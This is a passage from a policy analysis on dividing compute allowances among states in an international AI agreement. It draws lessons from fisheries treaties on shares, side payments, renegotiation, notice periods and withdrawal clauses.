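The members share out roughly 45,000 fishing days a year. Under the original formula, recent fishing in each zone counted for 60 per cent of a member's allocation and the estimated location of the tuna for 40 per cent. Members sell their days to fishing companies at or above a common minimum price, which has been $8,000 a day since 2015. Boats longer than 80 metres use a day and a half for each day they fish, and boats shorter than 50 metres use half a day.

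Skipjack follow warm water. During El Niño, the periodic warming of the central and eastern Pacific, they move east towards Kiribati, and in the opposite phase they return west towards Papua New Guinea. A member that has the fish but has run out of fishing days can buy more from a member with days to spare, so both earn something from the movement. *Bolster international cooperation*, a summary by the American environmental group EDF, describes the sharing as somewhat durable when the fish move, because access changes with where the fishing happens.

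The members' annual income from the fishery rose from about $60 million in 2010 to around $500 million by the end of the decade. Much of that came from acting together as sellers, because a company that refuses to pay has few other places to catch as much skipjack. The money gives each member a strong reason to stay, but it also means that the scheme is better evidence about running a successful cartel than about dividing a scarce resource among rivals.

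The scheme also has problems that compute allowances would share. Boats find and catch more fish per day as their equipment improves, so fishing pressure can rise even if the number of days stays constant. Companies have tried to classify days at sea as non-fishing days, which do not count toward the limit. Because a member's past fishing increases its future allocation of days, a member that wants a larger allocation has a reason to attract boats.

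### Four ways to share compute

Suppose members limit the compute that each country may hold. Also suppose that over the next five years a follower catches up with the leader, and a country with cheap energy builds its first large data centres. The table compares the main sharing rules. It splits the formula rule into one version based on capability and one based on population, because the two favour different countries.

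| Sharing rule | Who gains at signing | Who gains after five years | What members must measure | How a state could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap for every country | Countries far below the cap | Countries that get the most from the same compute | Compute in each country | Hide chips, or put them in an ally's territory |
| Caps in proportion to existing compute | The leader | Still the old leader | Compute on a base date | Build quickly before the date, or overstate stocks |
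| Formula based on capability | The leader | The follower that caught up | Results on agreed tests | Train models for the tests |
| Formula based on population | Populous countries with little compute | The same countries | Population | Very little scope |
| Tradable allowances | Countries with allowances to spare | Sellers, and buyers with better uses for compute | Compute used, and every trade | Under-report use and sell the difference |

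An equal cap is the simplest rule to explain, and Japan's demand for a common upper limit on warships shows how much equality can matter to a rising power. It requires the largest concession from the leader at signing, because the leader would have to switch off chips unless the cap were very high. It also gives an alliance of ten countries ten times the compute limit of a single country. This would probably benefit the United States more than China, which has fewer close allies with large data centres, so China might insist on counting each alliance as one member. But if the United States and China are the only members, an equal cap is the nearest equivalent to the cod split.

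Caps in proportion to existing compute are the easiest for a leading country to sign and the most likely to fail later. Like fishing quotas based on past catches, they reward past building, and they give the follower and the new data-centre country nothing for catching up. They do encourage countries to declare their chips at the start, because hidden chips would not count towards their allowance, whereas an equal cap would encourage countries to hide chips. To prevent a rush of building during the talks, members could choose a base date in the past, as on Georges Bank, but they would then have to reconstruct old chip stocks from sales and electricity records.

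Sharing by AI capability looks most like sharing a catch by where the fish are, and is probably the worst rule to copy. It would reward a country with more compute for making better models, and the reward would help it make better ones still. If countries with weaker models got more, every country would have a reason to make its models look weak. Countries can also fail to agree on what to count, as two did in the Greenland halibut talks despite having good shared data.

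Population is almost impossible to inflate, but the present leader would not accept shares based on it. If the United States and China divided a total by population, the United States would get about a fifth. Population also changes little in five years, so in practice the shares would be fixed, with a different justification. Population makes more sense for dividing benefits such as free access to models for health and education, where a leader gives up little by being generous.

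Tradable allowances can be added to any of the other rules, but the initial allocation still determines how the wealth is divided. Their main advantage is that they give a declining leader a lasting stake in the agreement. In the fishery model, country A overfished because it expected to have nothing once the stock had moved. A country with permanent allowances could sell them to the country overtaking it, so it would have less reason to rush to exploit its lead. Trading also raises security problems, because a leader may refuse to sell to a rival at any price, and a rich country could buy enough allowances to dominate the rest. Members could limit how much any one country may hold, or allow trade only for civilian uses that inspectors can check.

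Under any of these rules, members would also have to decide which country's limit a data centre's compute counts against. Cod quotas belong to the boat's country wherever it fishes, while vessel days belong to the country whose waters the boat is in. An American company's data centre in the Gulf could likewise count against the limit of the United States or of the host country. Counting by location would make inspection easier, but it would encourage companies to build wherever allowances are plentiful. A unit of compute, like a vessel day, also achieves more every year. Members would have to lower the total regularly to keep the same restraint as training methods improve.

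### Fixed shares and a formula in the A and B example

In the earlier example, the agreement between A and B yields 100 a year, of which A gets 60 and B gets 40. After B catches up, A could get 30 outside the agreement and B could get 45. Suppose each country's benefits follow its compute allowance, and B's share of the two countries' measured compute rises from 40 to 50 per cent. A and B could keep the original shares, or use a formula with either the first or the final Georges Bank weights.

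| Rule | A gets | B gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 60 | 40 | B leaves |
| Formula, 40% original shares and 60% current compute | 54 | 46 | Both stay |
| Formula, 10% original shares and 90% current compute | 51 | 49 | Both stay |

The fixed rule falls short by 5, and either formula makes up the shortfall without a negotiation. The formula that follows current compute more closely leaves B a margin of 4, compared with 1 under the other formula.

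Now suppose that B builds many more data centres, mainly to raise its measured share to 75 per cent, while the outside options stay the same. With a 90 per cent weight on current compute, B would get 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 75 = 71.5 and A would get 28.5. A could do better outside, so it would leave. With a 60 per cent weight, B would get 61 and A 39, and the agreement would hold. The more closely a rule follows a measure that governments can influence, the stronger their incentive to influence it.

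Trade alone would probably not keep B in an agreement with fixed shares. Suppose a tenth of the allowances is worth 16 to B but only 10 to A. If they agree on a price of 13, B ends up with 43, still less than the 45 it could get outside. B would stay only if it paid 11 or less, which would leave A at most 1 of the 6 gained from the trade.

A minimum share would protect A if B inflated its compute. If the agreement guaranteed each country at least 35, B would get at most 65 under any weights, and A would still be at least 5 better off than outside the agreement. The minimum has to exceed A's outside option by enough to allow for mistakes, but be low enough that B will accept it. In this example it could be between 30, A's outside option, and 50, the most that an agreement yielding 100 can guarantee both countries. This gives the countries a wide range to choose from if they are willing to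 set the minimum before either knows which of them will need it.

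## Paying countries that would otherwise lose

A minimum share limits how much a country can lose, but that share may still be worth less than what the country could get alone. The other members can then pay it to stay. The Pacific Salmon Treaty is a good test of how well this works, because Canada and the United States ran it for 14 years with almost no payments and have used payments since 1999.

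### The salmon treaty before 1999

Salmon cooperation between Canada and the United States centred on Canada's Fraser River long before the treaty. Under a convention ratified in 1937, the two countries split the river's sockeye and pink salmon equally. The returning fish reach the river through either the Strait of Juan de Fuca, where both fleets could catch them, or Johnstone Strait, which is entirely Canadian. According to Miller, in *North American Pacific Salmon*, an average of 16 per cent of the sockeye took the Canadian route between 1953 and 1976, and 46 per cent did between 1977 and 1985, after the ocean had warmed. Canada fished harder outside the waters that the convention covered, and its boats also caught more of the coho and chinook heading for American rivers. These catches made Washington and Oregon eager to settle.

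Alaska had much less to gain. Salmon feed in the north and return south along the coast, so Alaskan boats can intercept many Canadian fish, while few Alaskan fish pass Canadian boats. Alaska agreed to the 1985 treaty only after American tribes with treaty fishing rights promised that, while the treaty was in force, they would not sue to extend a 1974 court ruling to Alaskan waters. The ruling let the tribes take half of the salmon that would normally return to their traditional grounds. Their promise was a side payment in the form of legal protection. It gave Alaska a reason to accept the treaty, but little reason to make further concessions under it.

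The treaty's equity clause promised each country benefits equivalent to the salmon from its own rivers, but it still had no formula, and one would have been hard to write. A salmon has a market price, but it may be worth more to a sport fishery or a native community, and more still if it is one of the last breeding fish in its river. A joint committee tried to estimate how many of each other's fish the two countries were catching, but its few reports mainly documented how uncertain the estimates were and how far the two sides disagreed. For the first few years this did not matter, because Canada believed the catches roughly balanced.

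The warming then upset the balance. As Alaska's catch grew almost tenfold, its boats took more Canadian sockeye along with their own pink salmon. Canada asked for concessions, but Alaska could veto them because American law required the three American commissioners to agree among themselves first. Some Canadian negotiators had apparently not expected this rule, which Congress adopted when it put the treaty into effect. Canada's main complaint was by then about Alaska, but nobody offered Alaska anything in return for catching less.

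Cooperation collapsed in 1993, and Canada adopted an openly aggressive fishing strategy the next year. The two governments brought in a mediator from New Zealand, but the United States rejected his confidential report in 1996. Someone then leaked the report, which favoured Canada on the equity question, to the press. In 1997 about 150 Canadian fishing boats blockaded an Alaskan ferry in Prince Rupert for three days.

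### What the 1999 money bought

The two national governments eventually largely took over the talks from the commission and reached an agreement in June 1999. It replaced fixed catch ceilings with limits that rise and fall with the number of fish. The new rules also lasted much longer, 10 years for chinook and 12 for Fraser sockeye, so the parties had fewer chances to fight over them. The American share of Fraser sockeye fell to 16.5 per cent of the total catch, from an average of 20.5 per cent since 1985.

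The United States also agreed to pay $75 million into a fund for the northern border area and $65 million into one for the south, over four years. The funds could spend only their investment earnings, on research, habitat and wild salmon stocks. Canada added 250,000 Canadian dollars to each. Because the United States provided nearly all the money, Miller counts the funds as implicit side payments to Canada.

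Changed goals probably did more than this money to end the dispute. By 1998 Canada's coho and chinook were in such poor condition that its government cared less about balancing the catches and more about saving the remaining fish. The countries never settled how to measure equity, but they agreed to put the question aside, which Canada had refused to do when it had more fish. By 2002 the agreement had been working fairly peacefully for almost three seasons, although the funds had lost money on the stock market and had not yet paid for any significant project. Even a steady return of 5 per cent on $140 million would provide only $7 million a year for projects in both countries.

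The money may still have made it easier for Canada to sign, since its ministers could point to it as compensation for the claim they were setting aside. Payments inside the United States may have mattered at least as much. Alaska's catches stayed roughly the same under the new rules, and Miller and colleagues add that the state gained from new federal money for research, salmon enhancement and buying out fishing boats. In December 2000 Congress authorised $30 million for the buyouts and up to $100 million a year for restoring coastal habitat. Two years of that spending could exceed the total US contribution to the two funds.

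A later revision is better evidence of what a payment can achieve. In 2008 the parties agreed to cut chinook catch limits by 30 per cent off the west coast of Vancouver Island and by 15 per cent in southeast Alaska. The United States promised $30 million to soften the effect on Canada's fishing fleet, so this payment, unlike the 1999 funds, was for a particular reduction. But concern for weak stocks was again a major reason for the cuts.

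The current fishing rules took effect in 2019 and run to the end of 2028, and the two countries are now negotiating their replacement. In Raincoast's *In an era of scarcity, the Pacific Salmon Treaty must strengthen conservation* (February 2026), Nathan Meakes of the SkeenaWild Conservation Trust says they are doing so with fewer fish to divide and amid trade tensions. He campaigns for stricter conservation, but his complaint that the treaty has always been better at dividing catches than at addressing the causes of decline fits the earlier history. Scarcity helped the countries agree in 1999 because it changed what Canada wanted. It could also make both countries more protective of their remaining catch, and a payment might then have to be much larger.

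### The fur seal treaty of 1911

An older treaty in the same ocean relied much more on payment. North Pacific fur seals breed on a few islands, which in 1911 belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. Canadian and Japanese crews hunted the seals in the open sea, which was wasteful. Many of the seals they shot sank before the crews could recover them, and the crews also killed nursing females, whose pups then starved on land. On the islands, hunters could choose young males that the herd did not need for breeding.

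The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which signed for Canada, agreed to ban commercial hunting of fur seals at sea. In return, the United States and Russia each gave Canada and Japan 15 per cent of the skins from their islands. Japan gave each of the other three 10 per cent of the skins from its own, much smaller herd. The ban made the total gain large enough to share because hunters could now get the same number of skins by killing far fewer seals. The same reasoning applies when the cheaper of two fleets does the fishing and shares the savings.

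The payments also covered the years when there was little to share. The United States paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each as an advance on future skins, and promised each $10,000 for any year in which it stopped the killing altogether. It suspended commercial killing for five years from 1912, so without these terms Canada and Japan would at first have received almost nothing in return for giving up hunting. The American herd grew from a few hundred thousand seals at most to well over a million by the 1940s.

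Paying countries a percentage of the skins had an advantage over the salmon treaty's fixed sums because the payments grew with the herd. Countries that had been depleting the herd now gained from its recovery. The arrangement lasted three decades, until Japan withdrew in 1941, complaining that the larger herd was damaging its fisheries. Japan's share of the skins had suited it at first, but did not cover this cost as the herd grew.

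The treaty had easier conditions than an AI agreement would. Each country that owned seal islands controlled the killing there, and extra sealskins did not make Canada or Japan a military threat.

### Money, compute, models and revenue

The leading AI countries can offer several kinds of benefit. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides them into resources for building AI (such as compute and skilled people), access to finished systems, and a share of the financial proceeds. Much of the literature on sharing these benefits is about fairness to poorer countries. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), for instance, combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. A benefit used as a side payment only has to make staying in the agreement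 worth more to the recipient than leaving it.

| Form of payment | Can the supplier stop it? | Does the recipient keep it after leaving? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Only future instalments | Yes | It can pay for a rival programme |
| Chips delivered to the recipient | Only future deliveries | Yes, until they wear out | They directly strengthen a rival |
| Compute in the supplier's data centres | Yes, at once | No | The recipient depends on the supplier |
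| Use of models that the supplier runs | Yes, at once | No, apart from what it has learned | Similar models may be freely available |
| Share of revenue | Only future instalments | Yes | Companies resist, and profits are hard to measure |

Countries have a reason to stay in an agreement if the supplier can switch off their access to compute and models. The supplier can also set conditions on that access. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify what users are running, to check that nobody is training a high-risk model on shared compute. MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, proposes letting countries that join a halt use the members' supervised computing clusters for beneficial applications, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology for similar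 reasons, but recipients could keep much of the knowledge and equipment after leaving.

For countries without leading developers, this kind of access could be valuable and cheap to provide. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its developer's paid service cost about $18 a month, which Dennis and colleagues calculate was 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. But prices have been falling quickly, and free open-weight models are only months behind, so a country will not accept limits in return for something it could soon download. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so some countries would need power and networks before model access was worth much. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks, which could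 finance these.

ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, argues that no binding regime on extreme risks will win broad support unless access to AI is part of the same bargain. That is plausible for the many states that would be accepting limits on a technology they do not yet have, but less clear for a close follower of the leading country. China already has capable models, so access to slightly better American ones would be a small reward, and it would have to worry that the United States could cut off the supply or read the queries. It would probably value advanced chips much more, but the United States has tried hardest to keep those from it. In general, the more useful a benefit is to a rival, the more dangerous it is for the leader to provide.

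Access can also spread dangerous capabilities to people the agreement was not meant to help. Once a supplier hands over a model's weights, it cannot take them back if someone finds that the model helps to make a biological weapon. Dennis and colleagues favour controlled access for the most capable systems, at least at first, with the supplier running the model and restricting how users can modify it. Specialised systems for medicine or farming would be safer, and some governments might prefer them. These precautions reduce the risk of misuse but do not remove it, since a determined user can still ask a supervised model for help with something harmful.

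A share of revenue would be most like the fur seal skins, because it would grow with the industry. Dennis and colleagues describe one proposal, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns and sent the excess to a nonprofit, but it dropped the cap in 2025 as it sought more investment. A government that wanted to offer revenue to another country would do better to rely on taxes, or on a public fund that owned shares in AI companies and passed on the dividends.

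### Setting the payment between A and B

The A and B example shows how members could set such a payment. The agreement yields 100 a year, of which A gets 60 and B gets 40 before any payment. Suppose B catches up over five years, so that its outside option rises from 25 to 45 in equal steps and A's falls from 45 to 30. One simple rule is to choose the payment that leaves both countries equally far above their outside options.

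| Year | A's outside option | B's outside option | Payment from A to B | A keeps | B gets in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 45 | 25 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 42 | 29 | 3.5 | 56.5 | 43.5 |
| 2 | 39 | 33 | 7 | 53 | 47 |
| 3 | 36 | 37 | 10.5 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 33 | 41 | 14 | 46 | 54 |
| 5 | 30 | 45 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 57.5 |

B has no reason to leave until year 4, when it could get 41 outside and only 40 inside without a payment. A could therefore save 21 by paying nothing for the first three years. But B would then have to limit itself for those years with only a promise of later payments, and A would lose its best chance to show that it pays. Early payments would also keep B in if it caught up faster than expected, giving the members time to work out a new schedule.

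Paying everything at signing would not work either. If A paid all 52.5 at once, B would still get 40 inside the agreement and 41 outside it in year 4, so it could leave and keep the money. Annual payments avoid this because B loses the remaining instalments if it leaves.

Annual payments create the opposite problem, that A may stop paying. As long as B could get 45 outside the agreement, A has good reason to pay, because B would otherwise leave and A would drop to 30. But suppose B has kept its limits faithfully, let its best researchers go and used up its chips, so that by year 5 it could get only 35 outside. B would then stay even without a payment, so A could stop paying. The more fully B complies, the less credible its threat to leave becomes. B's government would foresee this and might keep a reserve programme going just to protect itself.

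A could answer this by depositing two years of payments, or 35, with a third party that both countries trust. If A stopped paying, the third party would give B 17.5 a year for two years while B rebuilt its programme. If B broke the limits, A would get the deposit back. The deposit should cover roughly the time B would need to recover its outside option, so it would have to be larger if B had dismantled more. The salmon funds were a weak version of this. The United States put the capital in early, but in instalments that Congress had to fund, and the yearly benefit depended on the stock market.

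Even large deposits might not be enough. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study whether the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They point out that if AI made the leader vastly richer, a penalty that looked heavy at signing could become trivial. The same growth would undermine a fixed payment. If every figure for year 5 in the example quadrupled except the payment, B would get 160 from its share and 17.5 from A, but could get 180 outside. Members could avoid this by setting the payment and the deposit as percentages, as the fur seal treaty did with skins.

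No percentage would restrain a leader strong enough to ignore everyone else. Patell and Guest also point out that a leader's intentions can change when its government changes or as it gains power. They think a credible promise is difficult to make if rivals are certain that the United States alone will gain such power, and more feasible if rivals are unsure. A rival that expects to catch up may also need the promise to hold only until then, which is five years in the example. A five-year promise is much easier to guarantee than a permanent one.

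### Payments that change the bargain

The form of payment can also change the figures in the table. Suppose that from year 5 A pays the 17.5 in chips, and each year's delivery adds 6 to what B could get outside the agreement. After three deliveries B could get 63 outside, more than the 57.5 it gets inside. A could raise the payment for a while, but it can give at most 30 before it would do better by leaving, which brings B only to 70. After five deliveries B could get 75 outside, so no payment would hold the agreement together. Chips wear out and become obsolete, which would slow this process. Paying with remote access to the same compute would largely avoid it, because B would lose the access when it left.

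Sharing technology can also start a race that might not have happened. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which a lagging country that receives technology enters a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, because it is now more likely to win. Paying money carries less of this risk, though a government can use the payment to cover other expenses and spend what it saves on its own AI programme.

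A country might also push ahead to be paid more for stopping. Atlantic salmon fishing shows how this could happen. Since 1991 the privately financed North Atlantic Salmon Fund has paid fishers in the Faroe Islands not to catch their quotas, and it later made similar deals in Greenland. For 2002, the international body that sets the limits gave Greenland a quota of 55 tonnes, although the scientific advice was zero. Conservation groups then paid Greenland's fishers to stop commercial salmon fishing for five years. Miller notes that some observers regard this as a dysfunctional conflict, but also that it could be a reasonable way to give Greenland what it needed to accept a closure. Both may be true, but a country has a reason to make a bigger threat if that would raise its payment.

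An AI agreement could reduce this incentive to race by basing payments on each country's position at a date before the talks began, or by paying for specific restraint, such as closing a named training site. The first method ignores later progress, so the payment might become too small to keep a country that had caught up for other reasons. Raising the payment to keep that country in the agreement would also reward any country that had raced to be paid more.

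Sometimes the available form of payment cannot keep a country in an agreement. In Diekert and Nieminen's model of moving fish, a country sometimes cannot be compensated with fish because its neighbour does not yet have any to give. An AI agreement that offered only a larger compute allowance could fail in the same way if the country it needed to keep already had all the compute it could use. Money or security guarantees might still work, unless the two countries' combined gains without the agreement would exceed what it yields.

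The herring agreements in the northeast Atlantic show the practical limits of such payments. The parties gave each other access to their waters, a payment in kind, and in 2003 Norway let foreign boats catch more of their quota in its zone in return for keeping a larger share. But Norway had 61 per cent of the catch and wanted 70, and Miller and colleagues report that the first talks for 2004 failed. Access was evidently worth less to the other countries than the fish Norway was asking for.

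### Who pays, and who receives

A government may agree to a payment that its own legislature or companies then block. Foreign transfers are rarely popular. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. A payment to a rival would be harder to justify than aid to a poor country, even if it greatly improved safety.

The 1999 salmon settlement overcame this obstacle by having federal taxpayers pay, while Alaska kept most of its catch and also received money. An American government could similarly buy model access or compute from its companies at a fair price and pass it on to the other country. The companies would gain a customer and have less reason to lobby against the agreement. This would not help companies whose main loss came from the limits themselves. They might need separate compensation, which would add to the cost of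 the agreement without giving the other country anything.

The recipient country has the same difficulty. The salmon funds paid for research and habitat, which did not necessarily benefit the Canadian fishing crews that lost part of their catch. Negotiators had also kept the final talks closed, and one participant told Miller that "Broad participation can have a downside". Closed talks may have been necessary to reach a deal, but some of the Canadians it affected felt that they had lost their say in the decision as well as their fish.

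In an AI agreement, paying the follower's treasury would not by itself satisfy the laboratories that had to stop their work, and they would be well placed to argue for leaving. Part of the payment should therefore go to the laboratories and their staff. MIRI suggests funding jobs in safer research for former AI developers, which would also make it more expensive for a country outside the agreement to hire them.

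## Writing the clauses on review, renegotiation and exit

The payment schedule for A and B worked because both countries knew in advance how fast B would catch up. Real negotiators will not know that, so they also need clauses on changing the terms and leaving the agreement. These clauses affect who has more bargaining power once the shares no longer fit, though negotiators may give them less thought than the shares themselves. The Norwegian Sea herring fishery shows what can happen when an agreement has almost no such clauses.

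### Herring: a new bargain every year

Norwegian spring-spawning herring collapsed at the end of the 1960s after heavy fishing and several poor breeding years. The remaining fish stayed in Norwegian coastal waters all year, and strict controls led by Norway rebuilt the stock. Miller and colleagues recount that in 1994 the herring left Norway's exclusive economic zone for the first time in 26 years. Iceland demanded a share of the catch, and the EU, Russia and the Faroe Islands pressed for joint management. Norwegians feared that fishing by more countries would undo a decade of restraint.

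They had some reason to worry, since the 1995 catch was almost twice what scientists recommended. In 1996 Norway, Russia, Iceland and the Faroes agreed on quotas, but the EU stayed out and fished at full capacity in international waters. That December all five signed the *Agreed Record of Conclusions of Fisheries Consultations* (1996), which gave Norway 854,000 of 1,498,000 tonnes, or 57 per cent. The arrangement covered only 1997 and had no review date, no notice period and no rule for 1998 if the next talks failed.

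For five years this did little harm. The parties met annually and kept the same percentages: 57 for Norway, 16 for Iceland, 14 for Russia, 8 for the EU and 5 for the Faroes. But Norwegian fishers believed the herring's migrations entitled them to at least 70 per cent. In 2002 Norway's share rose to 61 per cent at the expense of Iceland and the EU, and Norway kept pushing for 70. The next five-party agreement came in 2007, according to World Fishing. In *Management of Pelagic Fisheries in the North East Atlantic*, Bjørndal and Ekerhovd (2013) blame the breakdown on basing shares on zonal attachment, because the fish kept changing their migrations.

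The parties again failed to agree on shares in 2013, and the EU imposed sanctions on the Faroes during the dispute. In the talks for 2014, the Faroes proposed an interim division to last until a joint scientific group had worked out where the herring lived. Towers (2013) reported that the parties could not agree on this either. The EU then repeatedly postponed the herring talks because it wanted a mackerel deal first, according to the Norwegian government's *Norwegian Invitation to Conclude Coastal State Agreements* (2014), so the yearly herring deadline became leverage in the mackerel dispute.

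The table uses figures from the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Norwegian Spring-Spawning Herring* (2025), published in Iceland.

| Year | Catch that scientists advised (tonnes) | Sum of national quotas (tonnes) | Quotas as a share of advice | Actual catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 833,000 | 833,000 | 100% | 705,043 |
| 2013 | 619,000 | 692,000 | 112% | 594,014 |
| 2017 | 437,364 | 805,142 | 184% | 631,166 |
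| 2022 | 598,588 | 827,963 | 138% | 813,834 |
| 2024 | 390,010 | 446,928 | 115% | 394,162 |
| 2025 | 401,794 | 435,010 | 108% | – |

In 2017, Iceland raised its own herring quota from 46,000 to 103,000 tonnes. Norway and the Faroes later set their own shares at 76 and 22 per cent of the total, leaving 2 per cent for everyone else. In December 2024 the two agreed to take 64.18 and 10 per cent instead (Undercurrent News, *Norway, Faroes agree to cut shares in Norwegian spring spawning herring quota*, 2024). In return for its cut, the Faroese fleet could catch its whole quota in Norwegian waters, which mattered because the herring were spawning further north (SeafoodSource, *Norway, Faroe Islands sign herring sharing agreement*). The deal left 25.8 per cent for the other countries, which took about 34 per cent.

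In October 2025 Norway, Russia, Iceland, the Faroes and the United Kingdom set the total herring catch for 2026 at 533,914 tonnes, the amount scientists advised. Each again set its own quota, and they noted that none accepted the others' quotas, according to the herring record in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. Norway's fisheries minister credited the bilateral deals with easing the pressure on the stock, and said that Norway still wanted a division of the catch covering every country (Baird Maritime's *Herring quota increase for 2026 agreed by European coastal states* (2025)).

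The parties wrote a rule for the total catch, a long-term strategy that sets the limit based on the size of the stock. They promised to review it at least every five years, starting by 2023, but in October 2025 they were still drafting the request for scientists to evaluate it. Even so, the rule gives them a number to agree on each autumn, and they have no similar rule for dividing the catch.

### How long the terms should last

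Frequent renegotiation lets the parties adjust the terms as circumstances change, but each deadline also encourages a party to threaten to let the deal fail unless it gets more. The salmon treaty's short-term fishing rules gave Alaska repeated chances to use its veto. Long terms avoid this problem but let resentment build, as it did in Japan during the 14 years it was limited to 60 per cent of American naval strength.

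Yearly talks do not always turn into brinkmanship. Britain and Norway used to agree every year on access to each other's herring waters, and the UK government (2025) recorded that these arrangements had been stable since 2021. But only two countries took part, and they were settling access, not how to divide the stock.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued that when states are unsure how an agreement's benefits will be divided, a fixed term followed by renegotiation can serve them better than permanent terms. Her example was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ran for 25 years before its members decided to make it permanent.

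Negotiators can roughly estimate how long a term is safe. In the A and B example, each country starts 15 above its outside option, and B's outside option rises by 4 a year. B's margin is gone after 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 years, so the members should review the shares by the end of year 3. If B's outside option rises twice as fast, the margin lasts less than two years. Negotiators who cannot estimate the speed should assume the fast case, because reviewing too late could lose them the agreement, which is worse than spending some weeks arguing over an early review.

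Different parts of an agreement can also last for different lengths of time. The herring countries kept their reporting and inspection rules while they disagreed about quotas. An AI agreement could keep its inspections and overall compute cap in force for ten years or more and review the national shares every two years, so that a dispute about shares would not reopen everything else.

### The mackerel terms of December 2025

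The Faroes, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom took a different approach to mackerel on 15 December 2025. Under their record, also in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*, the arrangements apply through 2028 and then continue unless a party gives at least 12 months' notice or all four decide otherwise. The parties still set a new total each year, but they are not scheduled to renegotiate their percentage shares before 2029.

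The main difference from herring is what happens when nobody acts. A country that wants a larger share of the herring can refuse to sign, which leaves no agreed shares for the next year, whereas a country that wants more mackerel has to announce that it is leaving and then wait a year while the others prepare.

The *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations between the Faroe Islands and Iceland* (2025), a side deal, lets Icelandic boats catch 9,419 tonnes in Faroese waters in 2026, about 30 per cent of Iceland's quota. It applies only as long as neither country changes its mackerel share. If Iceland awarded itself a larger share, it could lose this access without any new negotiation.

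The evidence for these terms is thin. The arrangement is a year old, the EU is outside it, and no party has yet had to decide whether to give notice. Steadier shares also did not produce a cautious total. The four parties set a limit of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, against advice of 174,357. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, estimates the catch by all countries at about 400,000 tonnes, although that is roughly half the 2025 figure.

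### Who can call a review, and what applies if talks fail

A workable rule is to let each member call one review every two years, and to allow extra reviews when an agreed measurement crosses a threshold. Whoever benefits from the old terms would refuse a review that needed every member's consent, and if any member could demand one at any time, the agreement would be constantly renegotiated.

The rule for failed talks matters more, because it sets what each side can get by stalling. Suppose B has caught up, so that A's outside option is 30 and B's is 45, while their original shares were 60 and 40. If the old terms continue by default, A keeps 60 during the talks and has to offer B only a little over 45 to stop it leaving. If the agreement lapses, A gets 30 and B gets 45 until they reach a new deal, and dividing the gains from that deal equally would give B 57.5. The default alone changes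 B's result by about 12.

A default that applies a formula leaves members less to dispute. The version that puts a 90 per cent weight on current compute would give A 51 and B 49 if talks failed, and both would still do better than they would outside the agreement. Members would have to negotiate the formula at signing, but they would be less certain then whom it would favour.

If talks fail, it would be safer to keep the compute cap in force while the members' shares move by formula. If the cap lapsed too, the member most willing to race could threaten all the others, and a model trained during the lapse would still exist after the members settled.

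### Notice periods and escape clauses

Finke surveyed the exit terms of earlier agreements and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. The terms mostly cover a member that wants to leave early. The table lists several of these agreements beside the mackerel record. START and New START limited American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear weapons.

| Agreement | How long it runs | Notice for leaving | Must the leaver cite extraordinary events? |
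|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years, then until a member ends it | 2 years | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, later permanent | 3 months | Yes |
| START | 15 years | 6 months | Yes |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Yes |
| Paris Agreement on climate | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | No |
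| Mackerel record | Through 2028, then continuing | 12 months | No |

Finke gives a notice period of six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X of the treaty requires three. For a wider comparison, Finke cites *Exit, No Exit* (2010), in which Koremenos and Nau analysed notice periods in 86 international agreements. Four months falls at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements require longer. Security treaties in the table mostly require less, probably because a state that feels threatened will not wait two years. Finke also cites Koremenos and Nau for the point that exit rights give states a reason to join, since a state risks less by signing an agreement it can leave.

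The usual arms control withdrawal clause lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed its decision before the notice period ended, and withdrew in 2003. Many members still do not recognise the withdrawal. The 1993 episode suggests that a state can give notice as a bargaining move.

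An escape clause is milder than exit because it lets a member exceed a limit temporarily without leaving the agreement. The mackerel countries may each catch up to 10 per cent more than their quota in one year if they deduct the excess from the next year's quota. The herring strategy has the same provision, but suspends it when scientists forecast that the stock will fall below a set size.

An AI agreement could likewise let a member use 10 per cent more compute than its allowance if it used that much less the following year, except when agreed tests had recently found a dangerous ability. This would work less well than it does for fish, since the member would keep any model it had trained with the extra compute.

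### Why changed circumstances are a weak excuse

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the default rules in Articles 54 and 56 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply. A country that finds the terms unfair can then generally leave only with the consent of all the other parties, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

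Article 62 sets a deliberately narrow test for a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the effect of the change must be "radically to transform the extent of obligations still to be performed". A state cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty.

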